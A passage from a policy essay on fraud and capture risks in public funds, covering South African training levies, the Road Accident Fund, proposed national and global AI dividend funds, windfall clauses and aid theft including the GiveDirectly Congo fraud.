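The calculation is different for officials, who usually gain much less than the provider but can lose a career. Suppose an official gets R100,000 for approving a false claim and would lose pay and pension worth R1.5 million if dismissed. With a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, the expected loss is R75,000, which is less than the bribe, but with a 10 per cent chance it is R150,000, which is more. Modestly better discipline could therefore prevent many small bribes, provided that officials face it while they are still employed. In the Rubicon case, the disciplinary referrals came about eight years after the payment.

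People don't calculate this carefully. Someone with a failing business may take an advance, intending to pay it back. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime rather than procurement, but it fits the Brazilian results and supports spending money on quick follow-up instead of passing another law with heavier penalties.

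The fund can also reduce the gain from theft. If it had paid Rubicon R300,000 and visited a class before paying more, there would have been far less to steal and no need to pursue the case for eight years.

### People who report theft

Staff and learners often know about a fraud long before an auditor does. Rubicon's learners complained within months, and four of them gave sworn statements. Nexus finished its report three years later. But a provider who handles learners' stipends and signs their certificates can punish them for talking. A fund could pay stipends directly and occasionally text each learner to ask whether there was a class that week.

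Employees who report wrongdoing risk more. Manamela told parliament that whistleblowers at CETA had alleged intimidation and interference. In August 2021 gunmen killed Babita Deokaran, a health service finance official in South Africa's Gauteng province, outside her home after she had raised concerns about suspicious payments at a hospital. Six men pleaded guilty to her murder two years later.

South Africa's Protected Disclosures Act forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish workers for making a proper disclosure. The Act helps workers who can afford to fight a case after losing their jobs, but it doesn't provide income in the meantime or physical protection. A fund could add a reporting line run by an outsider, paid leave during an investigation and money for a lawyer.

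A fund could also reward informants. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over a fraud usually gets 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. For Rubicon that would have been R405,000 to R810,000, enough to make a worried bookkeeper come forward. But rewards can attract false accusations, and they give informants a reason to wait while the fraud grows. A fund could discourage waiting by reducing the reward for anyone who delays more than a few months.

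Reporting does little good if the fund withholds the result. The department gave parliament contradictory accounts of when it would publish a forensic report about CETA. Results would be harder to withhold if a rule made every forensic report public after, say, 90 days, with names removed where a prosecution requires it.

### Why well-audited funds look worse

Reported losses are a poor way to compare funds, because they depend on how good the auditors are as well as on how much was lost. Suppose two countries each have a fund of R1 billion. The first loses R100 million, and its good auditors find 60 per cent of it. The second loses R300 million, and its weak auditors find 5 per cent. The first country therefore reports R60 million in losses and the second R15 million, even though the second lost three times as much.

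The same thing can happen within one country. BankSETA reported R23.2 million in wasteful spending partly because it checked what providers had done with their grants. A SETA that never checked could report none. CETA's accumulated irregular expenditure rose from R871 million in the May 2026 account to about R956 million in October's, but the total alone doesn't show whether the administrator lost control of spending or his staff found old breaches that earlier managers had hidden.

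If ministers and journalists punish every fund that reports a loss, managers will learn to stop looking for losses. It is fairer to judge managers by how long they leave a known loss unaddressed, as with the expired claim at CETA.

Comparisons work better when someone uses the same method everywhere and chooses the cases at random, as in Brazil's lottery. For training funds, independent callers could ask a random sample of listed learners in each country whether they had attended the course. The share who said yes could be compared even if one country published thousands of pages of audit findings and the other published none. Until someone does this, South Africa's long record of scandals is good evidence of how its funds fail, but weak evidence that they are worse than funds in countries with less auditing.

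## Judging proposals for national AI funds

None of the national AI funds that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 has paid anyone yet, so there are no accounts to audit. A reader can still ask the same five questions about each: who pays, who appoints the board, who chooses the recipients, how the recipients get their money, and who checks for abuse and punishes it. An early policy paper can reasonably leave some of these questions open. But someone will have to answer them later, probably with less public attention, which would help anyone trying to capture the fund.

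### South Africa's AI Insurance Superfund

The vaguest proposal is the AI Insurance Superfund in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which mentions it four times in 86 pages. The department modelled the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund and wanted it to pay "individuals or entities harmed by AI-driven outcomes", but wrote nothing about its income, board, claims process or auditor. The department also left the design and funding of its new institutions until the 2026–27 financial year.

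The word "entities" would let companies claim. A bank that lost money through faulty trading software could apply alongside a person whom software had wrongly refused a loan, and would have better lawyers. The draft also doesn't define harm. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026) gives an unfairly refused loan and a damaging deepfake as examples, but the department dealt with deepfakes separately, by proposing clearer legal remedies.

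If the government set up the Superfund as a public entity, the Auditor-General would probably audit it anyway. That would not settle who has to act on her findings. Kaveer Beharee, the founder of a company called Ubiquity AI, made a similar complaint about the whole draft. A framework without capable and well-funded enforcement "is not governance – it is theatre", he told Schutters (2026), in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa’s AI governance landscape?*

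Other parts of the draft would have created new opportunities for patronage. The department proposed an AI Innovation Fund, and legal exemptions so that the government could buy directly from small companies and from startups led by women or young people. The aim is reasonable, because small firms often lose out in long tenders. But the exemptions are so broad that an official could use them to give a contract, without competition, to a friend who registers a startup. The department also wanted public tools for tracking procurement, which would help if they covered these direct purchases.

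### How the Road Accident Fund works

The Road Accident Fund compensates people hurt on South African roads and the families of those who die. Drivers pay for it through a levy of a little over R2 on each litre of fuel, which brings in somewhat less than R50 billion a year. A claimant has to show that another driver was at least partly at fault. The victim can no longer sue that driver, so the fund instead pays for medical care and lost earnings up to a limit. It pays for pain and suffering only if the injury is serious.

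Most claims need evidence about the crash, medical reports and an estimate of what the victim would have earned over the rest of her working life. Claimants therefore tend to hire lawyers, who can take up to a quarter of the award if they work on a no-win, no-fee basis. A doctor can exaggerate an injury, an expert can inflate the lost earnings, and an official can agree to a high settlement in return for a share.

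The fund has owed more than it owns for decades. Around 2020 its managers switched to an accounting standard that counts far fewer outstanding claims as debts. This cut reported liabilities by roughly R300 billion without changing what the fund would eventually have to pay. The Auditor-General rejected the method, and the fund took her to the High Court and lost. The fund had been paying outside law firms billions of rands a year to defend it, and in 2020 it dropped them. For some time afterwards nobody appeared for the fund in many cases, so judges granted claims without hearing its side.

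The SIU began investigating the fund in 2021 and found that it had paid some law firms twice for the same claims, about R340 million in all. In 2025 the board suspended the chief executive, Collins Letsoalo, over an office lease. He disputed the suspension. The transport minister then dissolved the board, and parliament's public accounts committee opened an inquiry.

Better managers could have avoided much of this, but the fund would be expensive to run even if everyone were honest, because people argue over fault in so many claims. A government commission recommended in 2002 that the country compensate victims regardless of fault. In 2020, the National Assembly voted down a bill to do so. Lawyers had campaigned against the bill, which would have taken away much of their work, though they argued, fairly, that some victims would have received less.

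### Proving that AI caused a harm

The department modelled the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund but could not use that fund's main test. Road Accident Fund claimants have to prove that a driver was at fault, whereas the Superfund would pay when nobody can work out who was liable.

A crash usually leaves damaged cars, a police report and hospital records, but an unfair loan refusal may leave only a letter. The applicant would have to show that software influenced the decision, that it made a mistake, and that a competent person would have decided differently. The lender holds most of the evidence and may have replaced the software since.

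Sometimes evidence shows that people were harmed but not which people. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants, and an audit finds that a fair system would have refused 900 of them. About 100 people were wrongly denied a loan, but each applicant has only a 10 per cent chance of being one of them. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 1,000 would lose. If each wrongful refusal cost R50,000, the total harm is R5 million. The Superfund could pay everyone in full, which would cost R50 million, or pay each applicant a tenth, R5,000. The smaller payments would add up to the total harm, and the fund could charge the bank for them, but nine-tenths of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. The bank and the applicants would also try to influence the auditor.

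Separating AI from other causes is even harder. If a company introduces AI software during a recession and dismisses its bookkeepers, some would have lost their jobs anyway. The department's wording does not exclude job losses, so the Superfund could end up duplicating unemployment insurance, with much more complicated claims.

Companies would also benefit from keeping poor records, because the Superfund pays when liability is unclear. To prevent this, a law could presume a company is responsible if it can't produce its records, and let the Superfund recover the payment from it. The department made some useful proposals for producing evidence. Organisations would name an official accountable for each AI system and tell people in plain language when an automated decision affects them, and an ombudsperson would hear challenges. The department did not connect these proposals to the Superfund.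 If the ombudsperson had to confirm a harm before the Superfund paid a fixed amount for it, officials would have less to negotiate over.

### Retraining without a mention of the SETAs

The draft has more detail on retraining. The department wanted to help workers in finance, farming, mining and logistics, send out mobile training centres, and offer micro-credentials (certificates for short courses) to unemployed people who learn online. The Quality Council for Trades and Occupations, which oversees job-related qualifications, would have helped standardise AI qualifications.

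However, the draft never mentions the SETAs or the skills levy. The seven bodies it lists as having key roles in AI policy do not include the department of higher education, which supervises the SETAs. The drafters may have wanted to avoid the SETAs, but they named no other body to award training contracts and no other money to pay for them. Unless the law changes, the levy will keep going to the SETAs and the National Skills Fund, so those bodies would probably deliver much of the retraining under their current boards and controls. Online micro-credentials would need particular care because a dishonest provider could claim for thousands of short courses, and inspectors would have no classroom to visit.

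### A withdrawn draft and an unpublished one

South Africa's cabinet had approved the draft AI policy before the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had to withdraw it over fictitious references. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). By September he had admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026).

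The Superfund could still be a good idea despite its false references, but apparently nobody checked them at any stage of approval, though looking up a reference takes a few minutes. As with large training grants, each person who signed may have assumed that somebody else had checked.

The public can't tell whether the Superfund is still part of South Africa's AI policy. The government does not plan to publish the redrafted policy until cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Van Rooyen reported that the policy team was working towards a deadline of 30 November. Less than a week before that date, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials had told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them. The committee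 was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. If the government still wants a Superfund, an Act would be a better place for it, because parliament could fix the fund's source of income, board and auditor in law.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which suggested a public wealth fund for the United States. The fund would invest for the long term in AI companies and other companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had offered to donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares to the government to start the fund. The two sides had not agreed final terms.

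These shares would be worth a lot to a government department but very little to each citizen. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values the company at $850 billion, so 5 per cent would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that every year, each person would get about $6, or a little over $1 if the stake were 1 per cent. Few people would complain if a payment that small went missing, so the fund could not rely on the public to notice theft until it had many more donors or its shares had risen enormously in value.

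OpenAI wants every citizen to benefit, but the published outlines leave open who would appoint the board, who would vote the donated shares, when the fund could sell them, and who would audit the fund.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a more demanding plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value every year to a fund for all American adults. OpenAI and its competitors would each have had to give up 5 per cent within about two years.

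President Trump likes the general idea of a public stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, recalls that Trump ordered two departments in 2025 to plan a national wealth fund and speculated that it could buy TikTok. Economists objected that a government running a deficit would have to borrow to invest. Donated shares avoid that objection, but the TikTok idea shows how easily a president could use a fund for a purchase that interests him. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a completed donation.

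### Sanders's tax paid in shares

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains how Senator Sanders's bill would obtain half of each leading AI company. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-off tax in shares. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business so that only the AI business was taxed. Companies would probably lobby hardest over this rule. A company that uses AI in its search engine, advertising and office software could save billions if officials agreed that one of these was not an AI business.

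The president would appoint the fund's seven board members, and the Senate would confirm them. A party that held both the presidency and the Senate could fill every seat with its supporters. These seats would be unusually powerful because the government would get voting shares and places on the companies' boards. For example, a loyal fund board could press a company to change what its chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people about an election, which would do more damage than stealing some of the fund's dividends.

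Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the shares' average market value each year. The fund could not sell the shares or bail out an AI company. The ban on sales would stop officials from selling shares cheaply to friends. But it would also keep the public dependent on one industry and make the promised payments hard to finance.

Paying 340 million people the $1,000 dividend that Sanders expects would cost $340 billion a year. At 5 per cent a year, the fund would need shares worth $6.8 trillion. Since the government would own half of the companies, they would together have to be worth about $13.6 trillion. The fund could not sell shares, so the cash would have to come from the companies' dividends. To give the government $340 billion, they would have to pay out $680 billion in total, roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 share index pay in a year. Sanders acknowledges that many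 AI companies are not profitable, and social programmes would also take part of the money, so the first dividends would probably be far below $1,000.

Sanders published the text of the bill in June 2026, before it had a number. Roll Call said it was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

### When the regulator owns shares

Both American proposals risk regulatory capture, even if no one steals from the fund or bribes an official. A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company's value rises, so it has a reason to avoid strict regulation, which can lower that value. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like the idea of a fund partly because it could protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and the consequences of failing to make a profit.

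Suppose a new safety rule would reduce OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85 billion. A government that owned 5 per cent of the shares would lose $4.25 billion on paper, and one that owned half would lose $42.5 billion. The US government already has a similar conflict of interest, because it takes 21 per cent of company profits in tax and loses revenue when regulation reduces those profits. But that loss is spread over years and hard to measure, whereas a share price can fall within minutes of an announcement. If the fund pays citizens a dividend, many of them will also have a reason to oppose the rule.

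American tobacco regulation offers some evidence of how payments from an industry affect the governments that regulate it. In 1998 most US states settled lawsuits against the tobacco companies in return for yearly payments that depend partly on cigarette sales. In 2003 a judge in Illinois ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a $10.1 billion verdict. The company warned that it might be unable to pay the states, and more than 30 of them, which had come to depend on the company, asked for a smaller bond. But states kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in bars and restaurants, so the money did not stop them from regulating. It seems to have influenced them most when the company's survival was at stake.

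David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. This may be because taxpayers pay a public body's fines, rather than because anyone wanted to protect its profits, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effects of government shareholding.

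A donor may also expect favours, such as lighter rules, a government contract or help in a crisis. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was not discussing a donation and had earlier clashed with the White House over AI safety guardrails. The administration could therefore end up regulating one company that had given it shares and another that had not. Nobody has shown that OpenAI received anything in return for its offer. A president who wants shares can also threaten companies that refuse to give them. A tax avoids most of these problems because every company above the threshold owes the same percentage. If a government accepts donations, outsiders could compare how it treats donors and other companies when it awards contracts, approves products and imposes fines.

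### Non-voting shares and independent trustees

One answer from supporters of public ownership is that the government could hold shares without using the votes, so that politicians can't run the company. It did something similar when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, accepting no board seat and agreeing to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But the government would still gain when the shares rose in value, so it would still have a reason to regulate gently. Giving up the votes would also defeat much of Sanders's purpose, which is to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. Whether the votes are worth having depends on whether one trusts future presidents to use them to block harmful AI.

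Independent trustees could manage the shares and have no contact with regulators. Their independence would depend on who can dismiss them, as it did for 1MDB's directors. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several boards whom Congress had tried to protect from removal, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office while they challenged their dismissals. A promise of independent trustees therefore offers less protection in the United States than it did a few years ago.

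OpenAI's preference for diversified investments may help more. If the fund sold its donated shares over a few years and bought a broad mix of investments, the government would have little to gain from protecting any one company. An American share index would not be diverse enough. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the S&P 500's value. The fund would need to invest worldwide, as Norway's does, but then it would no longer give citizens much of a stake in AI.

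Sanders's ban on bailouts partly answers the objection about crises. But Congress could repeal it, and would face pressure to do so if a company that funded everyone's dividend were failing. For a fund that exists only to give people money, a tax paid in cash seems safer than a large holding in a few AI companies. Shares make more sense if their value rises much faster than a government could raise taxes, or if the public wants a vote.

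### A basic income paid for by AI taxes

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. Roll Call quotes him as suggesting that governments could finance a universal basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, with "universal capital accounts" as an alternative. His outline gives no tax rate, payment or responsible agency.

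A basic income funded directly by taxes needs no investment board and doesn't require the government to own companies it regulates. Equal payments are also fairly hard to steal from real people, although they do little to keep fake recipients off the list. The main problem is the cost. Paying every American $1,000 a month would take about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Unless AI made the economy much larger, governments would have to start with a much smaller payment. Legislators could also cut the payment in any year's budget, as Alaska's did.

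### Shares that nobody can sell

Universal basic capital would give every citizen a share of the economy's capital rather than a regular payment from the government budget. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the policies economists have suggested for a world in which AI does every valuable task better than people. In the paper's model, production needs both machines, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the thinking and improves faster than companies can build machines, the supply of machines limits production, and their owners collect nearly all the income.

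The economists conclude that inequality would then fall and stay lower only if citizens owned some of the machines or received a basic income funded by taxing the machines' owners. Ownership is currently very unequal. They cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for publicly traded shares in the United States, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution, on a scale where 1 means that one person has everything. Their conclusion depends on AI becoming far more capable than it is now, and they compare the policies' effects on inequality, not their exposure to corruption. But if they are right, a payroll levy could not support people once AI is that capable, and fund designers would have to manage the risks of taxing or owning capital.

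Some proposals would forbid people to sell their shares. Russia's experience shows why. In 1992 its government began giving every citizen a voucher they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell. Inflation was very high and many people needed cash, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to managers and financiers who ended up owning much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would have made it much harder for those buyers to acquire so much.

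Banning citizens from selling their shares does not protect them from a bad fund manager. In Czechoslovakia's voucher scheme, Viktor Kožený's investment funds attracted hundreds of thousands of people by promising them ten times their money. Investors kept their holdings while much of the value disappeared, and a Czech court convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence in 2010. Citizens with non-transferable shares would be even more exposed because they could not sell. They would need at least the right to move their shares to another manager.

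People could also lose the income without selling the share. A lender might advance someone $500 in return for her next few dividends. Altman's 2021 essay proposed that courts refuse to enforce any sale of future payments or loan against them. That would deter banks, but an informal lender could keep the borrower's bank card until she has paid. The ban would also prevent someone who needs money for an operation from selling her share or borrowing against it at a fair rate.

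Ghost beneficiaries would be a bigger problem than in a temporary cash programme. A share that pays $1,000 a year for 60 years gives its holder $60,000, so an official could charge a lot for adding one invented citizen. Relatives would also have a reason not to report a death. However secure the shares were, the fund would have to compare its list with birth and death records every year.

### The proposals compared

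In the table, 0 means the proposal gives no answer, 1 means a partial answer or one with an obvious weakness, and 2 means a clear answer that would be hard to exploit. Sanders's proposal has the fullest answers, partly because it is a bill and the others are outlines. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a good payment system can't make up for a board that one party controls.

| Question | AI Insurance Superfund | OpenAI's wealth fund | Sanders's bill | Basic income from AI taxes | Universal basic capital |
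|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the money come from? | 0: no source named | 1: donated shares, on terms still under negotiation | 2: the same tax in shares for every company above a threshold | 1: taxes on AI companies or capital gains, with no rate | 1: shares in capital, with no agreed way to obtain them |
| Who appoints the board? | 0: no board described | 0: left open | 1: president and Senate, which one party can control | 1: no investment board needed, but no agency named | 0: no agreed rule for choosing managers |
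| Who chooses recipients? | 1: people and companies harmed by AI, with no test of harm | 2: every citizen | 1: everyone gets dividends, but politicians choose the social spending | 2: everyone | 2: every citizen |
| How do they get paid? | 0: no claims process | 1: directly, with no amount or date | 1: yearly dividends that depend on company profits | 0: no method or amount | 1: income from shares they can't sell, with no payment system |
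| Who checks and punishes? | 0: no auditor or penalties named | 0: left open | 1: bans on bailouts and share sales, but no auditor in the published outline | 0: left open | 0: left open |

Some of these scores are debatable. For example, Sanders's tax would deserve a 1 if companies could easily move their products outside the definition of AI. A legislature could fix the zeros in the last row more easily than most of the others by naming an independent auditor, giving the fund a deadline for acting on each finding, and specifying who loses their job if it misses the deadline. The Superfund would also need a definition of harm from AI, because without one an auditor can't tell whether it has paid the right people.

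## Sharing AI profits across borders

A government can tax AI companies or take shares in them only if it has some power over them, and the largest are in the United States and China. Many of the people who may lose work to AI live elsewhere. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to developing countries other than China. Companies or rich governments that want to share more will have to send money to some countries whose rulers are likely to divert it.

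### Promising to give away extreme profits

A windfall clause is a company's advance commitment to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed rates that work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

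The table applies these rates to world output of about $110 trillion, a figure implied by *The intelligence dividend*, a later proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.09% | Nothing | 0% |
| $275 billion | 0.25% | $1.65 billion | 0.6% |
| $1.1 trillion | 1% | $9.9 billion | 0.9% |
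| $2.2 trillion | 2% | $230 billion | 10% |

The clause therefore raises little until a single company earns more than 1 per cent of world output. The amount raised also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. If one company earned 9 per cent of world output, it would owe about $1.77 trillion. If ten companies earned 0.9 per cent each, they would owe $88 billion between them, a twentieth as much. A contract would have to count subsidiaries and spin-offs together, or a company could escape most of its debt by splitting itself up.

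O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that company directors could promise such a large gift without breaching their duty to act in the company's interest, because an American court would judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. In their example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for the wait and the low odds, they put the cost of signing at about $649 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

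The legal argument seems reasonable. A company can afford to sign because it will probably never have to pay. But if the profits do arrive, the promise becomes very expensive, and the company has a strong reason to get out of it.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profits above investors' limits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth more than $500 billion. That comparison is debatable, because those profits might never have come, and the nonprofit also got a right to more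 shares if the company's value rises enough. But the nonprofit gave up the most in the case a windfall clause is designed for, where the company becomes extremely profitable.

OpenAI's structure once required it to give away profits above a threshold. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) found no other company in the AI supply chain with such a requirement.

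A contract with an outside organisation would be harder to undo than a company's own structure, since the other party could sue, but it would still need careful drafting. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, which grew out of this idea, thinks the original clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of how to write such a clause under English law, warns that a company might pay dividends to avoid triggering the clause. It recommends banning specific tricks and adding a general duty of good faith. *The intelligence dividend* also proposes charging for the electricity that data centres use, because companies can move profits more easily than electricity use.

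### A trust for everyone alive

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) sketch several ways to hand out the money in a longer report on the clause. One is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. If it received the $488 billion from the example and the world had 10 billion people, each would get about $49 a year. If it paid only the roughly 700 million people now in extreme poverty, each would get about $700. Yelizarova would start with the poorest communities and expand as the money grew.

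Beneficiaries could in theory sue trustees who misused the money, but a farmer is very unlikely to hire lawyers in another country over $49. O'Keefe and his co-authors propose a better safeguard for another of their designs, a fund in which experts award grants. The fund's charter would give an outside organisation the right to inspect the managers' work and take them to court. Someone other than the managers would still have to choose and pay that organisation.

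The same design limits how much one country or one grant can receive, which limits what a thief can gain by bribing one manager. Managers could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country, but two managers could still trade favours, as members of a SETA board can, by approving grants for each other's countries. Publishing every manager's votes would make such trades easier to spot, but the authors suggest keeping votes anonymous, presumably to protect managers from pressure. A compromise would be to publish the votes after a few years.

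### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI. It would mainly have paid for computing power, data and training in poorer countries, so it was closer to a development programme than a dividend. Governments did not create the fund. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month, they only asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to suggest voluntary ways to finance such work. He was still looking for money in February 2026, when he told a summit in India that the fund should have $3 billion.

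Voluntary funds tend to raise too little money. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's foreign aid target of just 0.7 per cent of national income. One advantage of a small fund is that its early mistakes lose less money.

### Computing power and AI models instead of money

A donor can also share computing power or access to finished AI models. These are harder to steal than money because a minister can't deposit cloud computing credits in an offshore account. He can give them to a friend's company, which might resell them, but the cloud provider can see which accounts use the credits and withdraw them.

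Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They think providing technology often works better than sending money, and cite the spread of phones in poor countries. But Klinova, who heads AI work at the UN's innovation lab, notes that smartphones are now common in villages where people live on dirt floors without sanitation. She wants donors to pay for AI designed for poor countries' own problems, because companies have little reason to build it.

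Free access to AI also does nothing for people who can't get online. A laid-off miner without a phone needs money for food more than an AI subscription. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 per cent of people used the internet in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Access also gives the donor lasting power. If a country's hospitals come to rely on a foreign model, the foreign government can threaten to cut them off. Dennis and colleagues devote a section to this coercion, but say much less about corruption in the countries that receive the benefits. They mention that paying through local governments may raise "concerns about transparency and political interference". They also ask which institutions to trust where governance is weak, but don't answer.

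*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) treats sharing mainly as a contest for influence between the United States and China, and does not discuss corruption in recipient states. Wiaterek and Snoeij also contributed to the Oxford *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines redistributing money, transferring technology and controlling dangerous AI capabilities, and sets out what recipient states need to be ready. For money, the most useful test of readiness would be whether the country has an auditor who can publish what went wrong, which even a country with excellent engineers and data centres may lack.

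### How much aid ends up in tax havens

The best evidence on theft by national elites comes from World Bank aid. In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022) studied the 22 countries that depended on it most. They compared the dates of the Bank's payments with the amounts that people and companies from each country held in foreign banks. In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its yearly output, their deposits in tax havens rose by about 3.4 per cent, or 7.5 cents for every dollar of aid.

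A war or a financial crisis could have both brought in aid and driven money abroad. The economists checked for such events and got similar results. They also used only aid that the Bank had committed to earlier, which a sudden crisis could not have caused.

The data did not show who owned the accounts, but several findings point towards people in power. Deposits rose in places known for bank secrecy, such as Switzerland, but not in New York, London or Frankfurt. The increase was larger for more corrupt countries and for projects that the Bank later judged unsatisfactory. Leaked company records also showed more offshore companies linked to a country after it received aid.

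The true losses could be higher or lower than 7.5 per cent. UNU-WIDER's *Do elites capture foreign aid?* explains that its method misses stolen money spent within the country, such as on a house or a car. But some of the deposits may have come from contractors who did the work honestly and then hid their earnings from the tax office. That is tax evasion, but the aid still paid for the intended work.

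The result also applies only to very poor countries that rely heavily on aid. In a wider group of countries, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Global Issues' *World Bank Enables Foreign Aid Theft* (2024) reports an estimate of 15 per cent for the seven most aid-dependent countries. An AI fund meant to help the poorest people would therefore send much of its money where this kind of theft is worst. If its payments were large compared with the local economy, they could also make countries more dependent and the theft more tempting.

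### The fraud against GiveDirectly

GiveDirectly, an American charity, avoids governments almost entirely by sending money to poor people's phones. Between 2011 and mid-2023 it paid $670 million to 1.45 million people in 14 countries. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) describes how the charity's own staff stole from one of its programmes in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

GiveDirectly recipients normally register a SIM card, which works as their account, with an independent agent. In South Kivu, a province with armed militias and few roads, the nearest agent was often far away, so GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards. Some staff registered cards in villagers' names, kept those cards and put different ones in the villagers' phones. The money then went to the cards they had kept. The organisers of the fraud also recruited people in the audit team and the call centre, who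 suppressed complaints from families that had received nothing.

According to GiveDirectly, the thieves chose the most remote villages, where residents were least likely to complain. Newly hired auditors spotted signs of a similar fraud in another province in January 2023, five months after the first stolen payments.

How large the loss seems depends on what it is compared with. GiveDirectly concluded that thieves took just under $1.2 million from its Congolese operations in 2022, 0.8 per cent of what it delivered worldwide. But Beasley (2023), in *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*, reports that about $900,000 came out of $7 million planned for South Kivu over two years, or 13 per cent. The fraud hit 1,900 of the programme's 5,191 families, more than a third. The worldwide figure is useful to a donor choosing between charities, but it is a poor guide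 to the risk in places like South Kivu, and an AI fund for the world's poorest people would have to work in many such places.

GiveDirectly had recovered only $11,500 by November 2023. It promised to pay the families what they had missed, but The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts* reports that it would not compensate them for debts they had run up while waiting.

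GiveDirectly's record is still fairly good. It says it loses about 1 per cent or less to fraud each year, and quotes a former head of counter-fraud at Oxfam's British branch who says that estimates for aid organisations range from 2 to 5 per cent of income. These figures include only detected fraud.

### Four routes for the money

A global fund could pay a country's treasury, a separate national fund with its own rules, charities and other outside organisations, or individuals.

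| Route | Who could capture it | Cost | Does it bypass the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National treasury | Ministers, then local officials | Low, because the offices and staff already exist | No; the government sets the priorities |
| Ring-fenced national fund | Whoever appoints the board or can change the fund's law | Higher, because it needs its own board, accounts and auditors | Partly; it limits what a new government can change |
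| Non-government deliverers | Their managers, local staff and suppliers | Often high, because they duplicate public offices | Yes; they may also hire away the state's best staff |
| Direct payment to individuals | Staff who enrol people, and payment companies | Low if people have accounts and identity papers, high if not | Yes; voters can't choose a clinic instead of cash |

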